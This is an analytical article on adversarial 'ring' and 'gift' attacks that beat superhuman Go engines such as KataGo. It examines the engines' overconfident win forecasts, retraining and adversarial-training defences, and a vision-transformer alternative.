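In some games KataGo's estimate swings several times before the end. Many of these swings happen during a ko, a fight in which the two players could capture and recapture a single stone for ever. The rules forbid an immediate recapture, so each player first makes a threat elsewhere and retakes the stone after the opponent has answered it. *Game analysis* gives KataGo's forecasts for a game with a ko in which it used 4,096 visits:

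| Move | KataGo's forecast for itself |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273.

A calibrated forecast can also reverse, as in Lee Sedol's game, but the probability of each reversal is limited. If a forecast is right on average at every stage of the game, it can rise from 0.01 to 0.99 in at most about 1% of cases, because otherwise the average later forecast would be above 0.01. The same limit applies to a fall from 0.99 to 0.01. The first fall in the table, from 0.91, has a probability of at most 0.09/0.99, or about 9%. Two rises and two more falls follow, each with a probability of at most about 1%. If the forecasts were calibrated, such a sequence would occur in at most about one in a billion games. Wang and colleagues chose this game at random from those against the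 adversary.

Some of the swings may reflect real changes in the position. An experienced Go player, commenting on the team's summary for general readers, *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, observed that the adversary often blunders several times after reaching a won position. KataGo's estimate of under 1% may then have been correct with best play, and so may its estimate of 99% after the adversary's next blunder. Both would still be poor forecasts of the result, since an estimate of 99% has to allow for KataGo's own next mistake.

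### The log loss over a whole game

Wang and colleagues also plotted the average log loss of KataGo's forecasts in the games it lost to the adversary, using its self-play games as a baseline. KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. The log loss is well above the baseline for most of the game and comes close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

Log loss averaged only over lost games is normally weak evidence about calibration, but the selection makes little difference here because KataGo lost 97.3% of all games at this setting. If KataGo's estimated win probability were 99% at the same stage of every game, the average log loss at that stage would be 4.6 over the lost games and about 4.5 over all games.

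The recovery 40 to 50 moves before the end of the game is consistent with KataGo's estimate often collapsing only one move before the capture, because play continues after the capture. In the game with the ko, the adversary captured the ring at move 273 and the game ended at move 347. KataGo correctly put its chance of winning below 1% for all of the last 74 moves. The length of this final phase varies between games, which also smooths the curve. If KataGo still gave itself a 99% chance of winning in one game out of ten at a given distance from the end, those games alone would raise the average by 0.46, so the curve can approach the baseline only when KataGo has stopped forecasting a win in nearly all of the games.

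### Justified and false confidence

KataGo's high forecasts before its last chance to save the ring are a different kind of error from its high forecasts afterwards. In Pelrine's first example, KataGo was winning with best play until move 189, so a forecast of 99% at move 150 was justified as a judgment of the position. It may also have been a good forecast of self-play, because a copy of KataGo in the adversary's place would probably not have tried to capture the ring. But it was far too high as a forecast of the game against the adversary, since KataGo wins only about 3% of these games at 4,096 visits.

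Once KataGo can no longer force a win, a 99% forecast is also wrong under perfect play. This phase is usually short because the decisive mistake tends to come only a few moves before the capture. Most of the high log loss therefore comes from positions that KataGo could still have won. Treating every 99% forecast in these games as a misjudged position would greatly overstate how often the value head predicts the wrong winner under perfect play.

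The false forecasts may also be wrong for self-play, but this is less certain. A second copy of KataGo has the same weakness, so its search might miss the chance to capture the ring. The search would almost certainly find the capture when it is one or two moves away. Further from the capture, both copies might miss it, and the side with the ring might win after all. Retraining on self-play games that started from such positions made KataGo much harder to beat with this attack, which suggests that the results of those games contradicted its old forecasts.

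To measure this directly, a tester would have KataGo play both sides from positions where the ring is already lost. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test from a different position, which they constructed by hand. Black moves first and can force a win with a simple plan. Whenever White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two others. This eventually surrounds and captures a large white group, but the plan takes many moves and one wrong reply ruins it. When KataGo played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. A forecast that assumed perfect play would give Black a 100% chance of winning, and a calibrated self-play forecast would give 60%. The paper does not report KataGo's actual forecast.

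### People who copied the attack

People can carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played several engines himself. *Human games*, also on the project's website, lists his results. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each engine used 100,000 visits per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally have no chance. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

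His longest series was on the online server KGS against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest bot there at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games give a wide 95% confidence interval for his winning chance, from about 68% to almost 100%, but even the lower end is far above what any rating system would predict for an amateur against this bot.

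Pelrine then beat the bot after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A top professional with nine extra stones would win practically every game against any opponent, and an engine's starting self-play forecast should be very close to 100% for the side with that handicap. The handicap made the attack a little harder to set up, because the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the beginning, but it did not correct the bot's evaluation of the ring.

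In one of these games, played without a handicap, the bot may have overestimated its chances for longer than in a typical game against the adversary. By move 189, its ring could no longer escape, though it still had several liberties. The bot resigned only at move 237, after losing the ring. The record doesn't include the bot's win probabilities, but engines usually resign when their estimate is very low, so the bot's estimate probably stayed too high for much of that time.

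Other players have since used the same method to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on Pelrine's skill or on a fault in the team's software.

The adversary plays at the level of a novice. Wang and colleagues ran it as a public bot on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Tony Wang, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both colours. Adjusting for playing strength cannot correct KataGo's forecasts here, because a formula like Leela Chess Zero's would use the adversary's low rating to move KataGo's predicted winning chance even closer to 100%. KataGo's actual winning chance at 4,096 visits is about 3%.

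### Other engines

The second adversary trained only against KataGo, but it also won some games against two other superhuman engines. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%, 95% confidence interval about 3% to 12%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%, interval about 1% to 8%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. According to Wang, the adversary used the ring attack in the games it won.

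These low figures reflect the adversary's limitations more than the safety of the two engines. During the games, its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so it kept preparing for moves that the other engines did not play. The commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* says the adversary also appears to have memorised sequences that work against KataGo in particular. By this account, Go engines misjudge the same final positions but choose differently between moves that look equally good, so an engine can spoil the trap without detecting it. Human attackers tend to prevent such escapes, which is consistent with Pelrine's much better results against Leela Zero.

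*Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, also lists the engine Golaxy among those that lose to ring attacks. The team thinks a shared property is a more likely cause than a separate flaw in each engine. All of these engines use a convolutional neural network, but an engine the team built on a different type of network was also vulnerable.

None of the published results for other engines includes win probabilities, so they do not test calibration. If Leela Zero's estimated win probability was typically 99% in the middle of these games, a 6% loss rate would mean a calibration gap of about five percentage points. That gap is small compared with KataGo's, but the actual chance of losing would still be six times the estimate. The figures could be checked easily because both engines are open source and the team has published games.

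Wang and colleagues describe separate work in which a team at DeepMind trained an adversary against a copy of AlphaZero that played Go. The adversary won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. Estimates of that engine's strength range from the level of about the 300th-best human player to slightly superhuman. The team published few details of how the adversary won, so it may have exploited a different weakness from KataGo's. The results still suggest that training against a fixed opponent can find serious errors in engines other than KataGo.

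### An opponent selected to win

Wang and colleagues counted every game in their tests, including those that KataGo won. This avoids the bias that comes from collecting only an engine's losses. A tester who knows in advance that KataGo will play the adversary can fairly ask how often it will win after a forecast of 99%, and the answer is close to 3% at 4,096 visits. (Some games on the website are a selection. *Transfer*, for example, shows only games that the adversary won against ELF OpenGo.)

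However, the team trained this opponent over about a million games to beat KataGo, then tested the best version. The result shows that KataGo can predict an almost certain win and still lose nearly every time. It cannot show how often this happens against opponents who are simply trying to play well.

Ring-shaped groups are very rare in normal games. If one ordinary game in 10,000 contained such a group when the engine forecast a 99% chance of winning, and the engine lost 97% of those games, the error would add at most about 0.0001 to the expected calibration error in a test with one position per game. The true share is unknown, but KataGo had been public since 2019, many strong players used it, and the team knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

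Such positions were rare only as long as nobody looked for them. Players who know the method can build a ring on purpose, as Pelrine did in all 15 of his games without a handicap against JBXKata005. An engine's calibration in games played before the attack was known is therefore a poor guide to its results against those players.

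## Experiments with more search, retraining and a new architecture

Since players learned to build rings on purpose, researchers have tested whether more search, retraining or a new neural network architecture protects a Go engine against this attack. Nearly all the published results are win rates, which do not show whether the engine's forecasts improved. In most games against the adversary, KataGo can still win with best play until shortly before the capture. If a change only helps KataGo find the saving move in time, its earlier 99% forecasts come true even though the forecasts themselves have not changed. If a change corrects KataGo's evaluation of the ring, the forecast should also fall as soon as the ring is lost.

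### Win rates at up to ten million visits

Wang and colleagues let the second adversary play the KataGo network of June 2022 at much larger amounts of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows are about 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%. More search clearly helps, but the difference between one million and ten million visits could be due to chance. An appendix to the paper gives 76.7% for ten million. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. To save time, the team ran this search on 1,024 parallel threads, which usually makes it weaker than a single-threaded search with the same number of visits.

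If KataGo's forecast in the middle of these games were 99% at every setting, it would be about 96 percentage points too high at 4,096 visits and 71 points too high at ten million. The paper does not give the forecasts at the larger settings, so the true gap could be smaller.

Some of KataGo's extra wins came from the adversary's mistakes. KataGo won nine of the 50 games at a million visits, and in five of these Pelrine found a position that the adversary could have won by force. The adversary's search models KataGo as playing without search, so it probably predicted that KataGo would miss its last defence. When the team let the adversary simulate KataGo's search, it found the winning move in all five positions, with between 10 and 100,000 simulated visits. If it had gone on to win those games, KataGo would have won only four of the 50. A 99% win forecast for KataGo in one of the five positions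 matches the result of the game, although KataGo's position was lost.

### Positions with one last chance

To test KataGo's judgment separately from the adversary's mistakes, Pelrine hand-picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each was the last position in its game from which KataGo could still have won with best play. The table shows which kind of move KataGo ranked first. An inconclusive move, such as a threat that the opponent must answer, only postpones the decision.

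| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The first row contains only losing moves because Pelrine chose positions in which KataGo had made a mistake. The other rows are good evidence that search helps, but the positions are relatively easy because they come from games against an older version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with 256 visits or fewer.

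The finished adversary creates positions that are harder for KataGo. Wang and colleagues took five random games that this adversary won against KataGo playing with a million visits. In each game, they found the last position in which KataGo could still win and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five.

These experiments recorded KataGo's moves but not its win probabilities, and a wrong move doesn't imply a wrong estimate for the position. Under perfect play, KataGo's chance of winning in a last-chance position is 100%, so an estimate of 99% is nearly right even if KataGo is about to play the losing move. The estimate that needs to change is the one for the losing move. In the eight solved positions, the search must normally have lowered that estimate, or raised the one for the winning move, before it changed its choice, but it is unclear by how much.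 In the five unsolved positions, the estimate for the losing move was probably still far too high after a billion visits.

### Why averaging does not remove the error

AlphaZero's developers defended averaging because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree. This works only if the errors are largely independent. Suppose that the value head's error in each position is a shared part b plus an independent part with standard deviation σ. The error of the average over N positions is then b plus a random part with standard deviation

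σ / √N.

With σ = 0.2 and N = 10,000, the random part shrinks to 0.002, but b stays the same. If the network overestimates KataGo's chance by 0.9 because of a ring, and every position in the tree still contains that ring, the search estimate is also 0.9 too high. Fortresses in chess cause the same problem.

The search has to reach positions after the capture, where the stones are gone and the value head can account for their loss. Suppose a fraction f of the visits reaches these positions and returns a winning chance of 0, while the others return 0.99. The search estimate is then 0.99(1 − f), which is still 0.98 when f is 1%. Once the search finds the capture, however, it sends more and more visits along that line, because the capture is the opponent's best continuation. This would explain why KataGo's estimate often collapses within a single move.

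The number of visits needed grows quickly with the distance to the capture. When all moves look equally good, KataGo's selection rule distributes visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. If the policy head gives 10% to each move the adversary needs, and KataGo's replies make no difference, a line with three such moves gets about one visit in 1,000 and a line with four gets about one in 10,000. Making the trap longer by one move for each side then requires ten times as much search.

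### From the last chance to the capture

The adversary seems to use longer traps against deeper search. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 games that the adversary won against KataGo with 1,600 visits and 25 that it won against KataGo with ten million. They counted the moves between KataGo's last chance and the fastest possible capture of the ring, including any delaying moves that KataGo played. The average was 6.4 moves in the low-search games and 8.4 in the high-search games, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

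The low-search games used the older adversary and the high-search games used the finished one, so the longer traps may come from the finished adversary's additional training rather than from the difference in search.

Both samples also leave out the games that KataGo won. At ten million visits, KataGo probably escaped the shorter traps, which would raise the average gap in the remaining games. Judging by the team's data, this effect could be substantial, although the team argues that it cannot be because the adversary won 76.7% of the games. Six of the 25 low-search games had a gap of only three moves, and with more search KataGo found the right move in all six, five of them within 500,000 visits. Without these six games, the low-search average rises from 6.4 to 7.4, which removes about half of the difference between the two averages.

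### KataGo's retraining

Extra search leaves the value head as it is, whereas retraining can correct it. In December 2022, Wu began to start 0.08% of the engine's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. He chose them by hand from the games that the adversary's team had collected. He also added contrasting examples, in which the same group had different numbers of liberties or of real and false eyes. (An eye is an enclosed empty point of the kind a group needs to live.)

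KataGo still plays itself in these games, so Wu changed the positions in the training data but not the players. Both sides misjudge the ring, but the results can still correct the value head. When the capture is only a move or two away, the search finds it, and the side with the ring loses. The value head is trained on that result. Later searches can then detect the danger a few moves earlier, and further training games can extend the correction to earlier positions.

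The retraining worked against the original adversary. When KataGo did not search, the adversary won every game against the old network but only 118 of 2,000 (5.9%) against the network of May 2023. When KataGo searched with the newer network, the adversary won none of 400 games. Three differently built KataGo networks improved at about the same rate for a given amount of training data.

Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against retrained networks, and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued these attacks on later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* By then Wu had added more ring positions that players had found online, and the share of self-play games that used ring positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent.

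| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ring, after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | ring, after further training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | ring with a fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | gift attack | 512 | 0% |
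| May 2024 | ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | larger, oblong ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to the training, and by May neither attack worked well. The newer attack, with the larger ring, beat the May network more often than not. Tseng and colleagues developed it with only 293 GPU-days of training beyond the 1,098 they had already used for the previous ring attack. A GPU-day is one V100 graphics card running for a day.

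The retrained networks' forecasts may therefore be about right against one adversary and badly wrong against another. Suppose the May 2024 network forecasts a 99% chance of winning in the middle of a game. That is close to its 97% win rate against the earlier ring attack at 4,096 visits, but far from its 25% win rate against the adversary with the larger ring. Neither win rate shows how much of the value head's error remains.

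### The gift attack

In the gift attack, which does not need a ring, the adversary leaves a dead group in KataGo's territory and arranges the stones around it so that KataGo adds a second stone to one of its own, although both can then be captured. The adversary takes the two stones with a single stone. KataGo cannot recapture that stone immediately, because this would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary uses the extra move to make its dead group live.

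KataGo gains nothing by giving up the stones, with or without the superko rule. It trained with that rule, and its network receives the moves the rule forbids as input. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions this attack produces, although the adversary won only against recent ones.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo used 512 visits per move. Its estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. From move 206 onwards, it gave up stones several times without harm. At move 344, a similar gift revived a large group, and another at move 366 decided the game. KataGo could have won by not making these gifts, so 98% was a reasonable judgment of the position at move 24. However, this adversary wins 91% of its games, so if that forecast is typical, it is about 89 percentage points too high against this adversary.

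Search is a better defence against the gift attack than against the ring attack. The gift adversary's win rate falls sharply above about 1,024 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack works only within a narrow range of search, because KataGo has to search the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to find the damage that always follows a small, fixed number of moves later. In a ring attack, the adversary can make its plan longer. When Pelrine tried the gift attack himself, he succeeded against KataGo at one visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

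### When the forecasts of retrained networks fall

For the original network, Wang and colleagues plotted the log loss of the forecasts over the whole game. No such curve seems to exist for the retrained networks. The commentary in *Positional adversarial training* gives the moves at which KataGo lost its last chance and then the ring, which at least limits how long a forecast of victory could have been false under perfect play:

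| KataGo network | Opponent | KataGo's visits | Last chance | Capture | Moves between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | ring adversary | 65,536 | 210 | 217 | 7 |
| May 2024 | adversary with larger ring | 65,536 | 198 | 233 | 35 |
| December 2023 | Pelrine, copying the larger ring | 4,096 | 232 | 253 | 21 |

In the first game, a forecast of 99% was justified under perfect play until move 210. Even if the forecast stayed at 99% until the capture, it was wrong for only seven moves. In the second game, it could have been wrong for 35 moves. KataGo used some of those moves to try to capture the stones around the ring, which may mean that its search had already found the danger and the forecast had fallen, but these could also be ordinary attacking moves. The gaps of seven and 35 moves are not comparable with the averages of 6.4 and 8.4, which assume the fastest capture.

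Another of Pelrine's games is weak evidence that the retrained network can detect a nearby threat to a ring. KataGo, with 512 visits, had to choose between connecting a string of its stones to the ring and letting Pelrine capture them. Connecting would have lost the entire ring. KataGo played elsewhere and gave up the string, so its search had probably found the larger loss. It could still have saved the ring on its next move by capturing some of the stones inside, but it played elsewhere again and lost. Pelrine had failed more than 20 times with this version of the attack before he won.

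A fair comparison between old and new networks would align many games at the move where KataGo loses its last chance to win. If retraining fixed the win probability estimates, the new networks' average estimate should fall sooner after that move than the old networks' average.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method addresses each attack after somebody has found it. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate attacks by training KataGo and its adversary in turn, starting with the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze the new KataGo network and trained the adversary until it won again or reached a limit on computation.

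Each KataGo network learned to beat the adversary it trained against and generally beat all the earlier ones too. By the ninth round, KataGo won about 97% of training games against the latest adversary at 300 visits. After further training against the ninth network, that adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It used another ring attack, with a small diamond-shaped group inside the ring.

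Two other adversaries, trained without access to the first eight networks, won 81% and 91% of their games against the ninth network at 512 visits. Both also used rings. At 4,096 visits they won only about 5%, so the nine rounds gave some protection. The rounds also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits per move, it lost 66% of its games to the network the experiment started from.

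Adding games against the adversary also changes the value head's target, which becomes an average over two kinds of opponent, KataGo itself and the adversary. A half-built ring strongly suggests that the opponent is the adversary, so the network can learn a separate forecast for such positions. As KataGo gets better at beating that adversary, it wins most of these games, and the training results again support a high forecast. The network can therefore keep forecasting 99% and be well calibrated against the adversary it trained with, even if it has learned to counter only that adversary's plan. The next adversary's success suggests that the network did largely learn such a narrow defence.

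Nine rounds may also have been too few. The team spent 282 GPU-days on retraining KataGo and 5,114 on training the adversaries, about 18 times as much. The starting network had taken an estimated 21,681 GPU-days to train, so the retraining added only about 1.3%. Wang and colleagues noted that attacks on retrained networks need more computation for each gain in win rate. They thought that with much more training of this kind, attacking KataGo might eventually take too much computation to be practical.

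### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo and the other engines that lost to ring attacks use convolutional neural networks, although the closed-source engines only probably do. Each layer of such a network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to travel across a large group. Wu suggested that the network may have learned a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups.

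To test whether convolution is responsible, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine based on a vision transformer, using only self-play games. The network divides the board into two-by-two-point patches, and each layer can combine information from any patches, however far apart. At 65,536 visits per move, the engine won two of three games against professionals, and the team estimates that it is about as strong as the best human players.

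The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the engine at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the engine at that setting with a ring attack, which he found easier than his attacks on the retrained KataGo networks.

The transformer experiment also provides direct evidence about forecasts. The team built a position with a ring on a board of 11 by 11 points, in which Black is winning, and asked the engine for White's chance:

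| Position | Visits | Forecast for White |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ring | 512 | 79.9% |
| Complete ring | 2,048 | 6.5% |
| Ring broken by changing one stone | 512 | 1.7% |

The first and last figures are averages, and the first is taken over ten trials. Black is winning with or without the complete ring, so White's chance under perfect play should be 0% in every row. At 512 visits, the ring alone adds about 78 percentage points to the forecast. Four times as much search removes most of the error, so more search can correct a win estimate as well as the choice of move. This correction may be unusually easy on a small board, where the search has fewer moves to consider. The team built the position to expose the error, so the figures don't measure how often it occurs.

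The transformer engine became more vulnerable to ring attacks as it trained and grew stronger. A smaller convolutional network that the team trained for comparison also became more vulnerable, but at a lower level of play, so the transformer may be slightly more robust at a given strength. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the error. They also cite another team's hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which did better on ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

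### Explanations of the ring error

One possible cause is that self-play covers too few kinds of position. An engine that plays only copies of itself gets no practice against a plan that none of the copies would try. For example, the transformer lost one of its three games against professionals largely because it misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner sequence. Early KataGo networks had the same weakness, and Wu corrected it by adding positions from the sequence to the training games. The transformer trained without those positions. If narrow experience is the cause, any network trained by self-play should be affected, and the ring attack has worked on both architectures.

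Lack of experience cannot be the whole explanation, however. Retraining had included months of ring positions, yet the networks still lost to rings with a different size or inner shape. To a human player, these are all the same problem, solved by capturing the group inside the ring in time. Either the networks needed far more examples, or they learned to recognise particular rings without learning how rings work in general. The ninth network's losses favour the second, since it had faced nine adversaries that all built rings.

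Wu's hypothesis that the network counts liberties more than once around a ring fits the 11-by-11 position well, where changing one stone removed nearly the entire error. KataGo's network receives liberty counts as input, which Wu added because engines sometimes misjudged very large groups. The network therefore has the correct count, so any double counting must happen later, when it evaluates the safety of the whole group. The transformer's errors make an explanation based purely on convolution less likely. They do not refute Wu's idea, because a transformer can also learn to pass information from stone to stone, although its design does not force it to.

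KataGo's activations, the numbers that parts of its network compute for a given position, offer some support for this kind of explanation. When Wang and colleagues broke a ring, the few channels that changed most were all in layer 26. The same channels stood out when they kept the ring intact and compared the old network with one retrained on ring positions. Retraining thus appears to have changed how the network processes a ring, not only which moves it rates highest.

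The error may start before layer 26. Across nine networks from successive stages of training, the two retrained ones began to differ clearly from the others at around layers 16 to 22. The comparison also does not show that these channels affect the forecast. To test this, an experimenter could run the network on a position with a ring, replace these channels' activations with those from the broken ring, and read the value head's output. If the forecast dropped to about the right level, the channels would be part of the cause. The paper recommends studying the channels further but reports no such test.

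The explanations are compatible. Self-play may reward a shortcut for judging groups that works in nearly every ordinary game but fails on rings, and too few games contain a ring for training to correct it. Retraining would then fix the shortcut for rings like those in its examples, but not for others. This account fits the findings that retraining quickly worked against known attacks and that new attacks kept succeeding, but nobody has tested it directly.

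### KataGo networks since May 2024

In May 2024 KataGo began releasing stronger networks with a larger architecture. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these, because they would first have had to adapt their software. There appears to be no published test of a newly trained adversary against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, including the large one that the project adopted in April 2026. It is therefore unknown whether these networks still predict a win while losing a ring of stones. Their greater strength is weak evidence of safety, since the transformer became more vulnerable as it improved.

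Such a test should not take many resources, because it could start from the existing adversaries. To make it useful for calibration, researchers would have to record KataGo's forecast at every move along with the game's result, and include self-play games from positions where the ring is already lost.
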